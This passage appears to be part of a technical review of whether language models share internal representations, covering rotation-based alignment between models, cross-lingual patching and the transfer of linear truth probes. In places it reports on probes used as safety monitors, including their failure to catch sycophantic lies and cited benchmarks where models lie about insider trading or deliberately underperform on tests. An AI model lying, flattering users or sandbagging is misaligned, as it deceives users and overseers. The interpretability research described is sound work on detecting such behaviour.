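A rotation preserves every length, angle and distance, so it can align two models' activations only if these already match. An unconstrained linear map can also stretch some axes and erase others. Suppose both models represent truth along an axis, but that axis has a thousandth of the variance in one model that it has in the other. An unconstrained map can scale up the weaker axis to match, but a rotation can't. A good fit with an unconstrained map therefore shows only that one model's activations are linearly predictable from the other's, while a good fit with a rotation supports the stronger claim that the inputs are related to one another in the same way in both models.

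The idea comes from research on word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a single fixed vector. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues fitted a linear map between the embeddings of two languages, using known translations as anchors, and used it to translate other words. In 2015, Xing and colleagues restricted the map to a rotation, and later work usually found rotations more stable and accurate than unrestricted linear maps. The method worked less well between distant languages, or when the embeddings came from different kinds of text, because the shapes of the two spaces differed too much.

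Rotations also do nearly as well as free linear maps on larger models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed, for each of thousands of words, the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They used language models from five families, with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each pair of models, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 words that shared no stem with the first set. Steering with the rotated directions had 92% of the effect of steering with directions from a free linear map. This is good evidence that models arrange their output words similarly, but a direction that makes a model produce the word "true" does not necessarily separate true statements from false ones.

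Failing to align two models with a rotation is weaker evidence against a shared concept than succeeding is for one. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that if two models give identical output scores for every input, their final-layer activations are related by an invertible affine map, meaning a linear map plus a shift. The proof assumes that the activations and the output weights each span the whole space. The map need not be a rotation, so two models can behave identically even though one stretches an axis that the other compresses.

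### Too few anchors

When there are far fewer anchor pairs than activation entries, a rotation can align almost any two sets of activations. Two independent random vectors with 3,584 entries, the width of Qwen 2.5 7B, are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically about 0.017 in magnitude. If a hundred such vectors from one model and a hundred unrelated ones from another are scaled to similar lengths, the vectors within each set are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a rotation can carry one set approximately onto the other.

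For n random anchors with d entries each, where n is much smaller than d, the best rotation leaves a squared error of about n/(2d) times the squared length of the targets. With 100 anchors and 3,584 entries, this is 1.4%. On a new pair of unrelated vectors, the same rotation leaves an error of about 200%, no better than without rotation.

Real activations occupy fewer effective dimensions, which makes the problem milder, but *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) finds that noise and high dimensionality still make rotation-based distances hard to estimate from small samples. Shuffling can correct the distance for chance, as in the calibrated version Gröger and colleagues used. To show that the map itself works, researchers need to test it on anchor pairs that were not used to fit it. The test pairs also should not be near-copies of the fitted pairs,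 which is why Murphy and Brostow excluded words with shared stems.

### Anchors that miss the concept

The anchors may also leave part of the map undetermined. After centering, n anchors span at most n − 1 directions, and any rotation or reflection of the remaining directions fits the anchors equally well. Suppose activations have three entries and both models represent truth along the third, but the anchors vary only in the first two. One solution leaves the third axis unchanged and another reverses it. Both have the same error on the anchors, but a truth probe transferred with the first solution has an AUROC of 1, compared with 0 for the second.

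This freedom can be harmless when the test inputs resemble the anchors. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fitted rotations between languages inside single models, using 750 claims and activations with at least 3,072 entries. Directions outside the span of those claims carried at most 1.7% of a held-out claim's activation, and choosing a different rotation for them changed AUROC by less than 0.001.

It is more dangerous when the concept of interest never comes up in the anchors. Lee and Kondor ran the same unlabelled text through Qwen 2.5 7B and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. They fitted a map with ridge regression, which finds a free linear map but penalises large weights. Then they used the map to apply probes from the larger model to the smaller one. The AUROC depended on which text supplied the anchors (jailbreaking means trying to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules):

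| Anchor text | Sentiment | Toxicity | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 film reviews | 0.966 | 0.596 | 0.523 |
| Safety-related chat messages | 0.871 | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| All sources together, 21,000 texts | 0.963 | 0.905 | 0.942 |

The 5,000 reviews outnumber the activation entries, so the map doesn't fail on safety concepts because of too few anchors. Film reviews vary widely in sentiment but hardly at all in whether they try to jailbreak a model, so the fit in that direction is based almost entirely on noise. Testing on held-out film reviews would not have exposed the problem, because the map works well on them. The held-out pairs have to vary in the concept the researcher wants to transfer.

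Lee and Kondor also varied the number of anchors and measured the average AUROC over five concepts. With a rotation, the score rose from 0.679 with 100 anchors to 0.751 with 20,000. With ridge regression, it rose from 0.734 to 0.843, and reached 0.864 with a larger pool of 76,000 that included repeats. The rotation stopped improving after 20,000 anchors, so its shortfall probably reflects a real difference in geometry between the two models. The probes' directions carry over, but only if the map can stretch and compress axes. For these concepts, the evidence favours a shared, linearly readable representation over fully matched relations.

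The ridge map also worked between models from different developers. The five probes scored between 0.669 for jailbreaking and 0.972 for sentiment when carried from Qwen to Mistral 7B. Four of the five were near chance on a model with random weights, so the map wasn't simply creating the concepts from the text.

Lee and Kondor propose a way to anticipate failures without labels from the target model. Their map keeps only the directions spanned by a chosen set of probes, so they measure how much of a new probe's direction lies within that span. Across 18 concepts, this share correlated with AUROC after transfer at 0.74 to 0.80. However, when they removed the jailbreaking probe from a similar set, it still transferred with an AUROC of about 0.93, even though only 16% of its direction lay within the span of the others. They suggest that the toxicity and harmful-content probes partly captured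 the same concept.

### Models that each learned one language

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (August 2026), Zhou, Salhan and colleagues used rotations to test whether models that had each learned a single language arrange meanings alike. Most of their experiments used the Goldfish models, which Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained separately for 350 languages, each with its own vocabulary (*Goldfish*, 2024). Zhou and colleagues chose nine languages, including English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. Each model has 125 million parameters and 768-dimensional activations, and was trained on the equivalent of about 1,000 megabytes of English text.

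They began with CKA, comparing sentences with their translations for all 36 pairs of languages. They averaged each sentence's token activations, giving later tokens more weight. At the last layer, the average CKA was 0.78 for matched sentences and 0.17 after shuffling. CKA rose with the amount of training text and was higher for related languages, such as English and German (0.82), than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64). Agreement on individual words was weaker, at 0.38 against 0.03 for shuffled pairs. To check that the result wasn't peculiar to Goldfish, they compared five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, and found averages of 0.71 for matched sentences and 0.18 after shuffling.

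They then fitted rotations on about 5,000 translated sentence pairs for each pair of languages, keeping 20% for testing. For each test sentence, they rotated the source model's activation and found the most similar one among the target model's activations for the test sentences. The rotation retrieved the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 81.4% for an affine map, 80.9% for a small neural network and 0.2% without any map. When they added the training sentences to the search, the rotation's accuracy fell to 77.5% and the affine map's to 66.3%.

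The affine map did worse at retrieval even though the activations it produced were closer to their targets, with an average squared error of 0.439 against 0.689 for the rotation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that minimizing squared error makes the affine map rescale axes unevenly, which distorts the angles that retrieval relies on. A rotation preserves those angles. Rotations worked even better in the middle of the network, where retrieval between English and French reached 98.1%.

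These are strong results, because the test sentences were new and an unrelated pair of models should retrieve almost nothing. But retrieval only requires the right sentence to be closer than the others. If a rotated activation has the same length as its target and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, the error is 89% of that length, but the correct sentence is still retrieved if all the others have lower similarity.

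The actual errors were about that large. At layer 8, across four language pairs, the norm of the rotation's error was 79% to 93% of the norm of the target activations. Between 68% and 74% of the squared error lay outside the 50 directions in which the target activations varied most. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models agree along their dominant directions and that their differences are spread across the other directions. They suggest that the mismatch may not matter if the model doesn't use those other directions.

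Low variance along a direction doesn't show that a model ignores it. The retrieval results could be just as good if the models represented topic in the same way but differed on a minor axis such as truth. Some of the success may also come from names, numerals and sentence length, which translation preserves.

A second comparison of single-language models found weaker agreement. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* compared BERT models trained on English, French or Chinese, using translations of *The Little Prince*. Zada and colleagues fitted a rotation on 825 sentences, then correlated the rotated activations with their targets on the remaining sentences. The correlation averaged 0.115 relative to untrained models and peaked at 0.154 in the later middle layers. This result is compatible with that of Zhou and colleagues, who had about five times as many anchors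 and measured retrieval. Mismatches in minor directions lower a correlation over whole activations but may not affect retrieval.

*Double Trouble* (2026) uses a baseline that would make such numbers easier to interpret. It fits a rotation on English words and measures how much two models still differ on held-out concepts, then compares this with the difference between models trained only on English. Zhou and colleagues give no same-language baseline for retrieval, so it is unclear how many of their failed retrievals are due to the difference in language.

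### Patching facts from one model into another

The third experiment tested whether a model can use the rotated activations. Zhou and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one model's run with one from another run or another model. For example, the English model processes "The capital of France is" while the German model processes the German for "The capital of Japan is". At the last token of the word for Japan, the experimenters replace the German model's activation with the rotated English activation for France, at every layer from a chosen one through the last. They then check whether the German model gives Paris a higher probability.

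The test is demanding in some respects. They had fitted the rotation on averages over whole sentences, and now applied it without refitting to a single word in the middle of a prompt. They used 30 countries, which gives 870 ordered pairs of different countries, and patched from English into five other languages. The results across those languages were:

| Activation patched into the target model | Success rate |
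|---|---|
| The target model's own activation for the other country | 76% to 98% |
| Rotated English activation | 66% to 85% |
| Random vectors with the English activations' mean and covariance | About 50% |

English activations patched in without rotation did worse than chance, so the rotation transfers something the target model can use. The random control makes it unlikely that any perturbation of the right size would be enough.

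However, the paper counts a trial as a success if the log-probability of the donor country's capital rises at all. A trial where the probability of Paris rises from 0.01% to 0.02% while Tokyo stays at 90% would count. This measure therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim that the patch flips the model's prediction.

A stricter measure would require the donor's capital to gain more than the capital of the country in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues report this measure only for the affine map, not for the rotation. The affine map failed, often because it raised the prompt country's own capital more, so they excluded it from the main comparison.

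A vague signal could also produce many successes. If the rotated activation encoded only that the prompt named some country other than Japan, the German model would assign less probability to Tokyo and more to most other capitals, including Paris. Random vectors are a poor control for this because they may not represent a country at all. A better control would be to patch in the rotated activation for Italy and check how often the probability of Paris rises. If it rose as often as with France, the France activation would have conveyed little beyond the category "country".

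The choice of layer also inflates the rotation's success rate, because the experimenters picked whichever of eight starting layers gave the best results for each target language. In a separate test between English and German, they fixed the starting layer in advance, and the success rate for capitals was 79.7%, compared with 85% for the selected layer. The effect remains, but they don't report fixed-layer results for the other four languages. The 870 pairs also come from only 30 countries, so they are far from independent and the reported confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

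The fixed-layer test covered seven kinds of facts, and the rotation beat random vectors on all of them, though the margin and the chance level varied. For the continent of a country, the rotation succeeded 53.3% of the time and random vectors 5.3%. For the composer of a work, with 56 pairs, the figures were 78.6% and 64.3%. On two of the seven, the rotated English activation did better than the German model's own, so that supposed ceiling isn't strict.

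Finally, these models are small. Chang and colleagues found that the Goldfish models write more grammatically than much larger multilingual models in many languages, but score close to chance on tests of reasoning and reading comprehension. They may therefore have no representation of truth or harmfulness worth comparing. For the billion-parameter models, Zhou and colleagues measured only CKA. Their patching experiments show that a rotation can transfer some factual content between separately trained models, but not whether it can transfer a more abstract concept.

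### Disjoint text as a test for training-corpus artifacts

Models trained on different languages have little training text in common, unlike the models in most comparisons. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used an unconstrained linear map to transfer steering directions between Llama 3 models of different sizes. They assumed that training data overlapped heavily within each model family, so their result is about as likely if the models share a training-corpus artifact as if they share a concept. The families that Murphy and Brostow compared probably share much web text too.

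Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 lines from each corpus to check how separate the corpora were, and found that at most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English corpora were English. If models aligned only because of training on the same passages, these models should have aligned very little. Their alignment is therefore much stronger evidence against that explanation than similar alignment between two English models would be.

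Corpora in different languages can still contain the same content. Chang and colleagues' sources include Wikipedia, translations of the Bible and Tatoeba, a collection of example sentences with translations. Zhou and colleagues also used Tatoeba as one of the four collections for their comparisons, so some of their test sentences may have been in the training data. FLORES, another of the four, is safer because Chang and colleagues kept it out of training. They found fewer than 10 of its 2,000 sentences in the training text for 98% of languages. The average CKA was slightly higher on FLORES (0.78) than on Tatoeba (0.75), so leaked sentences probably don't explain the agreement. The retrieval results can't be checked this way because they pool all four collections.

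Training models on separate text also doesn't remove habits that writers of every language share. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a truth direction can arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. True statements presumably cluster in French newspapers and Arabic encyclopedias just as they do in English ones, so models trained on them could learn the same direction for the same reason. Such a direction would pass a test with disjoint corpora and might work well for monitoring ordinary prose, but it could fail on text that mixes true and false statements. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the habit, for example by training a model on text in which true statements don't cluster.

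### Why unmapped probes may disagree

Studies that skip alignment can make concepts look more model-specific than they are. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, looked for a direction that represents willingness to put a person's needs ahead of an assigned task. He fitted difference-of-means probes in three models on 35 pairs of empathic and unempathic texts, then tested them on 15 more pairs, where the AUROC at each model's best layer was at least 0.996.

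Cadile then ran the probes on 12 texts written by one of the models, Phi-3-mini. He reports a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of empathy for Phi-3-mini's own probe, but −0.06 for the probe from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 for the one from a version of Llama 3.1 8B. He concludes that all three models represent empathy but use different directions, and that a probe would need an alignment such as Procrustes to work in another model.

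Comparing directions from two models requires a map between their activation spaces. The models could represent empathy identically up to a rotation, and their directions would still look unrelated before alignment. A failure to match without a map is therefore about as likely if the concept is shared as if it isn't.

But a missing rotation can't explain these correlations. The three models' activations differ in size (3,072, 3,584 and 4,096 entries), so each probe must have scored texts using its own model's activations. If all the probes tracked empathy, their scores on the same texts should agree without any alignment.

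Chance could account for much of the disagreement. With 12 texts, a 95% confidence interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.61 to 0.53, and one around 0.18 runs from about −0.44 to 0.68. The probes may also have learned an artifact of their training data. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training texts under instructions to prioritise either human wellbeing or efficiency, and a probe that detects their style under those instructions could score perfectly on the test pairs and fail on Phi-3's writing. Cadile suspects that the Phi-3 probe measures a lack of focus on the task more than the presence of empathy. A fair test of whether the models share the concept would need probes that work on new writers within each model, a map fitted on text that varies in empathy, and far more than 12 texts.

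## Linear probes that transfer from one dataset to another

Within one model, a probe trained on one dataset can be applied to another without mapping between activation spaces, because all the activations use the same axes. If the probe fails, misaligned axes can't be the reason. Researchers who have run this test on truth disagree about the result. Some report a truth direction that works on almost every dataset, while others report a separate direction for each task.

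### Early successes and the problem of negation

Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on statements comparing numbers, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", and tested them on statements translating Spanish words. The two datasets share neither a topic nor a sentence pattern, but the probes correctly labelled more than 95% of the translations as true or false in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models. Transfer also improved with model size. True and false statements separate along opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along a common direction in the larger one. Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements linearly.

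Negation was already a known problem for truth probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried to repair probes that failed on negated facts by adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training set. Accuracy on negated facts rose from about 40% to only 53–60%. Their probes were small neural networks, which can overfit more easily than linear ones, but linear probes can also fail on negation. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a single direction on affirmative statements in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction's AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones.

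Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this reversal of true and false with two directions instead of one. In their model, the activation for a statement is roughly

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-dependent direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

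For example, take t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and ignore μ. A true affirmative statement has activation (1, 2) and a true negated one has (1, −2). Their false counterparts have the opposite signs. A probe fitted on affirmative statements points along (1, 2). It scores a true negated statement 1 − 4 = −3 and a false one 3, so it misclassifies every negated statement. Fitting on both polarities can find the probe (1, 0), which classifies all four kinds correctly. When Vicidomini did this, the AUROC on negated statements rose from 0.079 to 0.954.

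The summary of *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on lies that a model generated in more realistic scenarios, where ordinary logistic regression reached 79%. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted the general direction in Qwen3-32B on statements about cities and Spanish words, along with their negations, then applied it unchanged to 15 models adapted from Qwen3-32B. Its AUROC on new statements was between 0.94 and 1.00, but at a 1% false positive rate it detected only half of the positives in the median model.

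### More training data, and separate tasks

Negation is one way a narrow dataset can mislead a probe, and there are presumably many others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, therefore trained probes on many kinds of data at once. They first fitted a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54% of the answers in eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then fitted probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which came from three kinds of task absent from the training data. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model whether the answer was right. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the data mattered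 much more than the amount.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as support for a universal truth direction, and the test was fair because the task types were new. But 70% is a modest score. Logistic regression reached 79% when the training data included the eight test datasets, so much of what a linear probe can use did not transfer. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo also generated many of the false answers, and a shared writing style could account for part of the transfer.

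Azizian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their seven question-answering datasets, finding that training on varied tasks didn't make their probes transfer well. A probe fitted on six of the tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the six other tasks' probes also fell short, even though they used labels from the seventh task to choose the weights. Replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small neural networks gave no improvement.

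Some of this disagreement arises because the probes predict different things. Marks and Tegmark, like Bürger and colleagues in their simple tests, tested whether probes could predict if a statement in the input was true, while Azizian and colleagues tested whether they could predict if the model's own answer was correct. A model could represent "Paris is in Japan" as false without representing that it has just made a mistake in a long calculation. Poor transfer from trivia to mathematics may therefore be better evidence about how models represent their own errors than about how they represent truth.

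### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sets of findings by testing many kinds of truth in one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used five types of statement:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, in which the model judges whether a described action is wrong

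Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, and the ethical examples came from an existing dataset. Ying and colleagues also included three earlier benchmarks, in which a model lies about insider trading, lies in a role-play or deliberately underperforms on a test.

Two further datasets were designed to separate honesty from factual truth. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered a science question with no other context. A user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer then asked the same question. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counted as a lie, because a false one was what the user had asked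 for.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples of the kind it was fitted on. Probes fitted on any of the five truth types also did well on the other four, reaching 0.99 when fitted on definitional statements and tested on empirical ones. These figures are slightly inflated because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe that gave the best transfer among the five. The same probes scored close to 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying. A probe fitted on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best probe fitted on a single dataset.

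The two failures have different implications. In the sycophancy data, the probes miss a kind of lie that a safety monitor ought to catch. In the expectation-inverted data, a perfect detector of factual truth would get every label backwards and have an AUROC of 0. A score near 0.55 means that the probes' outputs track neither factual truth nor the user's instruction once the model is playing a dishonest person. The probe fitted on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths, as one would expect if it had partly learned factual truth with the labels reversed.

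The joint probe's scores also don't show what it detects. It has to label a true statement honest in an ordinary conversation and dishonest after the role-play prompt, so it can't be detecting factual truth alone. Going against the user's wishes doesn't explain the labels either, because in the sycophancy data the user wanted the lie. One linear readout can reproduce all of these labels even if they don't share a single concept. Even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss some deception, since *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

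### Why raw cosine similarity misleads

Azizian and colleagues supported their conclusion with the low cosine similarities between their probes. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) makes a similar argument from three tasks. It reports that no two of its correctness directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31 in any of five models, and argues that a single generic concept of correctness would have produced strongly aligned directions.

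This reasoning fails if probes with different weights make similar predictions, which can happen because activations vary much more along some axes than along others. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries, h₁ with variance 100 and h₂ with variance 1. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but they compute h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, which both depend almost entirely on h₁.

Ying and colleagues compare probes a and b with a covariance-weighted cosine instead:

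cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. In the example, the weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. The raw cosine can also overstate how similar two probes are. The probes (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) have a raw cosine of 0.98, but their weighted cosine is 0, and their scores on this data are uncorrelated.

In the activations that Ying and colleagues collected, fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192 carried most of the variation. A probe's weights on the remaining dimensions are largely noise, which can hide real agreement between two probes. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the raw cosine. Many pairs of probes with a raw cosine near zero transferred well. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the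 weighted cosine's R² was always at least 0.95, while the raw cosine's fell as low as 0.01.

The fit of 0.98 is less remarkable than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was fitted to the test dataset and is nearly perfect on it. The other must therefore do equally well if the correlation is 1 and get everything backwards if it is −1, and it will usually be near chance if the correlation is 0. Ying and colleagues leave open why the relationship is so close to a straight line between those points. The measure also can't predict transfer to a domain that nobody has labelled, since it needs a probe fitted there.

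The weighted cosine therefore removes one argument for separate truth directions, but it doesn't explain the failed transfers, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

### Shared and specific directions can coexist

Two datasets can share a truth direction even if a probe trained on one fails on the other. In the negation example, the probe (1, 2) fails completely on negated statements, although (1, 0) works on both affirmative and negated statements. A probe uses whatever separates its training examples, so if a narrow feature separates them more strongly than a general one, the probe will rely on the narrow feature.

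Successful transfer doesn't show that there is a single truth direction, either. Suppose true and false statements in two datasets differ along both axis 1 and axis 2. A probe on either axis will transfer perfectly between them. If only axis 1 tracks truth in a third dataset, a researcher could not have determined from the first two which probe to prefer. A transferable direction can also exist alongside others that work in only one dataset.

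To look for such a mixture, Ying and colleagues removed directions in two stages:

1. They fitted a probe on all the domains together and took its direction v, scaled to unit length. They then subtracted from each activation h the part that lies along v, which leaves h − (v·h)v, and fitted a new joint probe on what remained. Repeating this gave a series of perpendicular directions. They went on to remove directions shared by smaller groups of domains in the same way.
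2. With the shared directions gone, they fitted probes on each domain separately.

The first joint direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next four also did well across all domains. Most second-stage directions worked in their own domain but performed near chance in the others. Ying and colleagues conclude that models represent truth with directions that range from those that work in every domain to those that work in only one.

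One underlying truth axis can yield several perpendicular probes, so the number of general directions may overstate the number of distinct axes. For example, if truth lies along (1, 0) but the fitted probe is tilted to (1, 1), removing the probe's direction turns a true statement's (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which leaves some of the truth signal for the next probe to find. The domain-specific directions may be probing-data artifacts, because once the shared signal is gone, a probe may succeed by detecting a pattern in how Gemini wrote the false statements in that domain.

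A second experiment used LEACE, a method that removes all the information a linear probe could use to predict a label. Ying and colleagues erased one truth type at a time and refitted the probes. The probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but their transfer held up for some domains and fell sharply for others. This suggests that many directions are shared by only some domains. A model they fitted to these results assigned the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains.

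### Whether a joint probe finds anything shared

A probe fitted on several domains can succeed even when each domain represents the concept along a different direction. Suppose true and false trivia statements have activations (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), while true and false arithmetic statements have (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The joint probe (1, 1, 0) classifies both domains perfectly, but it is only the sum of two narrow probes. If truth in medicine lies along the third axis, the joint probe will perform at chance on medical statements. An activation with thousands of entries can contain many such narrow directions.

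Azizian and colleagues found that adding together seven probes, each fitted on one task, worked about as well as fitting a single probe on all seven tasks. The joint probe did only slightly worse than each task's own probe. They argue that the separate directions must be nearly perpendicular, since overlapping ones would interfere. That doesn't follow, because directions that point partly the same way would reinforce one another when added. Ying and colleagues also found a strong joint probe, but the two groups drew opposite conclusions.

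Vicidomini's results in a small model support the same conclusion. On well-known facts, a direction taken from the main axis of difference between matched true and false sentences had an AUROC of 0.938, close to the 0.989 of a fully fitted logistic probe. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the direction scored 0.638 and the probe 0.841. Vicidomini's explanation is that the truth direction changes with the material, and the fitted probe can combine several versions of it, which a single axis can't do.

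The removal experiment is some evidence against this explanation. In the trivia and arithmetic example, removing (1, 1, 0) leaves true trivia and true arithmetic pointing in opposite directions, so a second joint probe would fail, but Ying and colleagues found five joint directions that worked. Sums of narrow directions could still explain all five if each domain had several, and the second stage of their experiment found more than one in many domains. They acknowledge that the general directions may be superpositions of specific ones. When a reader asked a similar question about the general direction in *Truth is Universal*, Bürger replied that the team could not rule out that it was a combination of other features.

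A probe trained on a mixture of domains may learn one shared direction or a sum of narrow ones, and a high score on those domains is about equally likely either way. Leaving a whole domain out of training, as Liu and colleagues did when they reached 70%, helps tell the two apart. A shared direction should carry over to the missing domain, while a sum of narrow ones should do so only by luck. The evidence so far is discouraging for sycophancy, since probes fitted on four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic lies.

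### Chat training and steering

That score of 0.62 comes from the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. In its base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, the score was 0.74. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the score was 0.74 in the base model and 0.59 in the chat model. Ying and colleagues infer that chat training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods, and they suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is a correlation across a few pairs of models. In the two Qwen pairs, the change in alignment appeared only when they penalised large probe weights more heavily.

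A truth probe can still work after its model is trained further. Liu and colleagues fitted a probe on a chat model and ran it unchanged on a copy that they had fine-tuned to judge truthfulness, and the probe's accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. The frozen direction in *Social Priors* also still worked after adaptation. Those tests concerned factual correctness, so they would not have revealed a change in how the model represents sycophancy.

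Ying and colleagues tested steering in Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They separately added the general direction and the domain-specific ones at layer 15. On average, the odds of the right answer over the wrong one rose by about 5% with the domain-specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. This suggests that the model does not use the general direction to decide what to say. If it did, steering with that direction should make the model more truthful on many subjects.

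The domain-specific directions that worked did so mostly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm, which is consistent with sycophancy being the reason the general direction did poorly. The test favoured the specific directions because many of them came from factual datasets. The effects were also too small to change answers reliably, and the experiment covered only one model. The result casts doubt on whether a good general probe is also good for controlling a model, but it doesn't show that models don't use a general truth direction.

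### Layer, task and instructions

Whether a probe generalises can depend on the layer it is fitted on, even within one dataset. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. By layer 8, a probe fitted on simple statements about cities classified new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, it labelled almost all negated statements backwards. By the middle of the network, the same kind of probe worked on both.

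Poulis and colleagues traced this change to the two directions that Bürger and colleagues had described. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-dependent one, whose share was shrinking. The two-dimensional picture may therefore describe a stage in the computation rather than its outcome. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in a 13-billion-parameter model. The direction separating true from false statements and the direction doing the same for their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles later, and finally aligned. Two teams could therefore study the same model and disagree about negation because they chose different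 layers.

Transfer also depends on the type of task. Probes for arithmetic became accurate only in later layers, and they transferred poorly from sums with one operation to sums with two or three. Probes fitted on single facts about cities transferred to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but they did badly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. This difficulty began with lists of three cities and appeared in all four models that Poulis and colleagues tested.

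This last failure isn't clear evidence of a separate truth direction for counting. Even a probe fitted on the five-city statements reached an AUROC of only about 0.75 on new ones, so there was little information about truth for another linear probe to find. The model may not have worked out whether those statements were true. Poulis and colleagues leave comparing such probes with the model's own performance to future work, and without that comparison it is hard to tell whether a probe failed to transfer or the model didn't know the answers.

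Instructions changed the results even when the statement stayed the same. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" Probes fitted on bare arithmetic lost much of their accuracy when the question was added, especially in the layers where arithmetic truth had first become readable. But when the question was present in both fitting and testing, arithmetic probes transferred almost perfectly to simple facts, which they had not done without it. A prefix of random words had little effect. A neutral request to read the sentence shifted the layers at which truth became readable but did not produce the same transfer, so the request to judge correctness itself seems to matter. The benefit varied by model family, and in Google's Gemma 2 models the question mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks to simple facts.

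## Shared wording and format as the cause of probe transfer

A probe can transfer between datasets because both contain the same accidental cue. Suppose that, in each of two datasets, the word "reportedly" appears in 90% of the false statements and 10% of the true ones. A probe that responds only to this word labels 90% of each dataset correctly, even if the two have no topic in common. If someone rewrites the second dataset so that "reportedly" appears in 10% of the false statements and 90% of the true ones, the probe's accuracy on it falls to 10%. Its AUROC also falls, from 0.90 to 0.10.

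The usual tests don't detect this problem. In a random split, the word goes with falsehood as often in the test examples as in the fitting examples, so held-out accuracy is also 90%. A transfer test exposes the cue only if the second dataset lacks or reverses it. Many datasets share such cues because researchers reuse templates or have the same language model write examples for several datasets. Researchers therefore need to check the successful transfers in the dispute over truth probes for such cues before counting those transfers as evidence of a shared direction.

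### How much the text alone predicts

The simplest check is a wording-only baseline, a classifier that uses only surface features of the text and is trained and tested on the same data as the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical one for prompts labelled safe or unsafe. It counts how often each word occurs in a prompt, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. Since the probe is also a logistic regression, the two differ only in their input. The study also tested baselines that used word pairs, short strings of characters or prompt length alone, and chose the character-based one because it was the most accurate.

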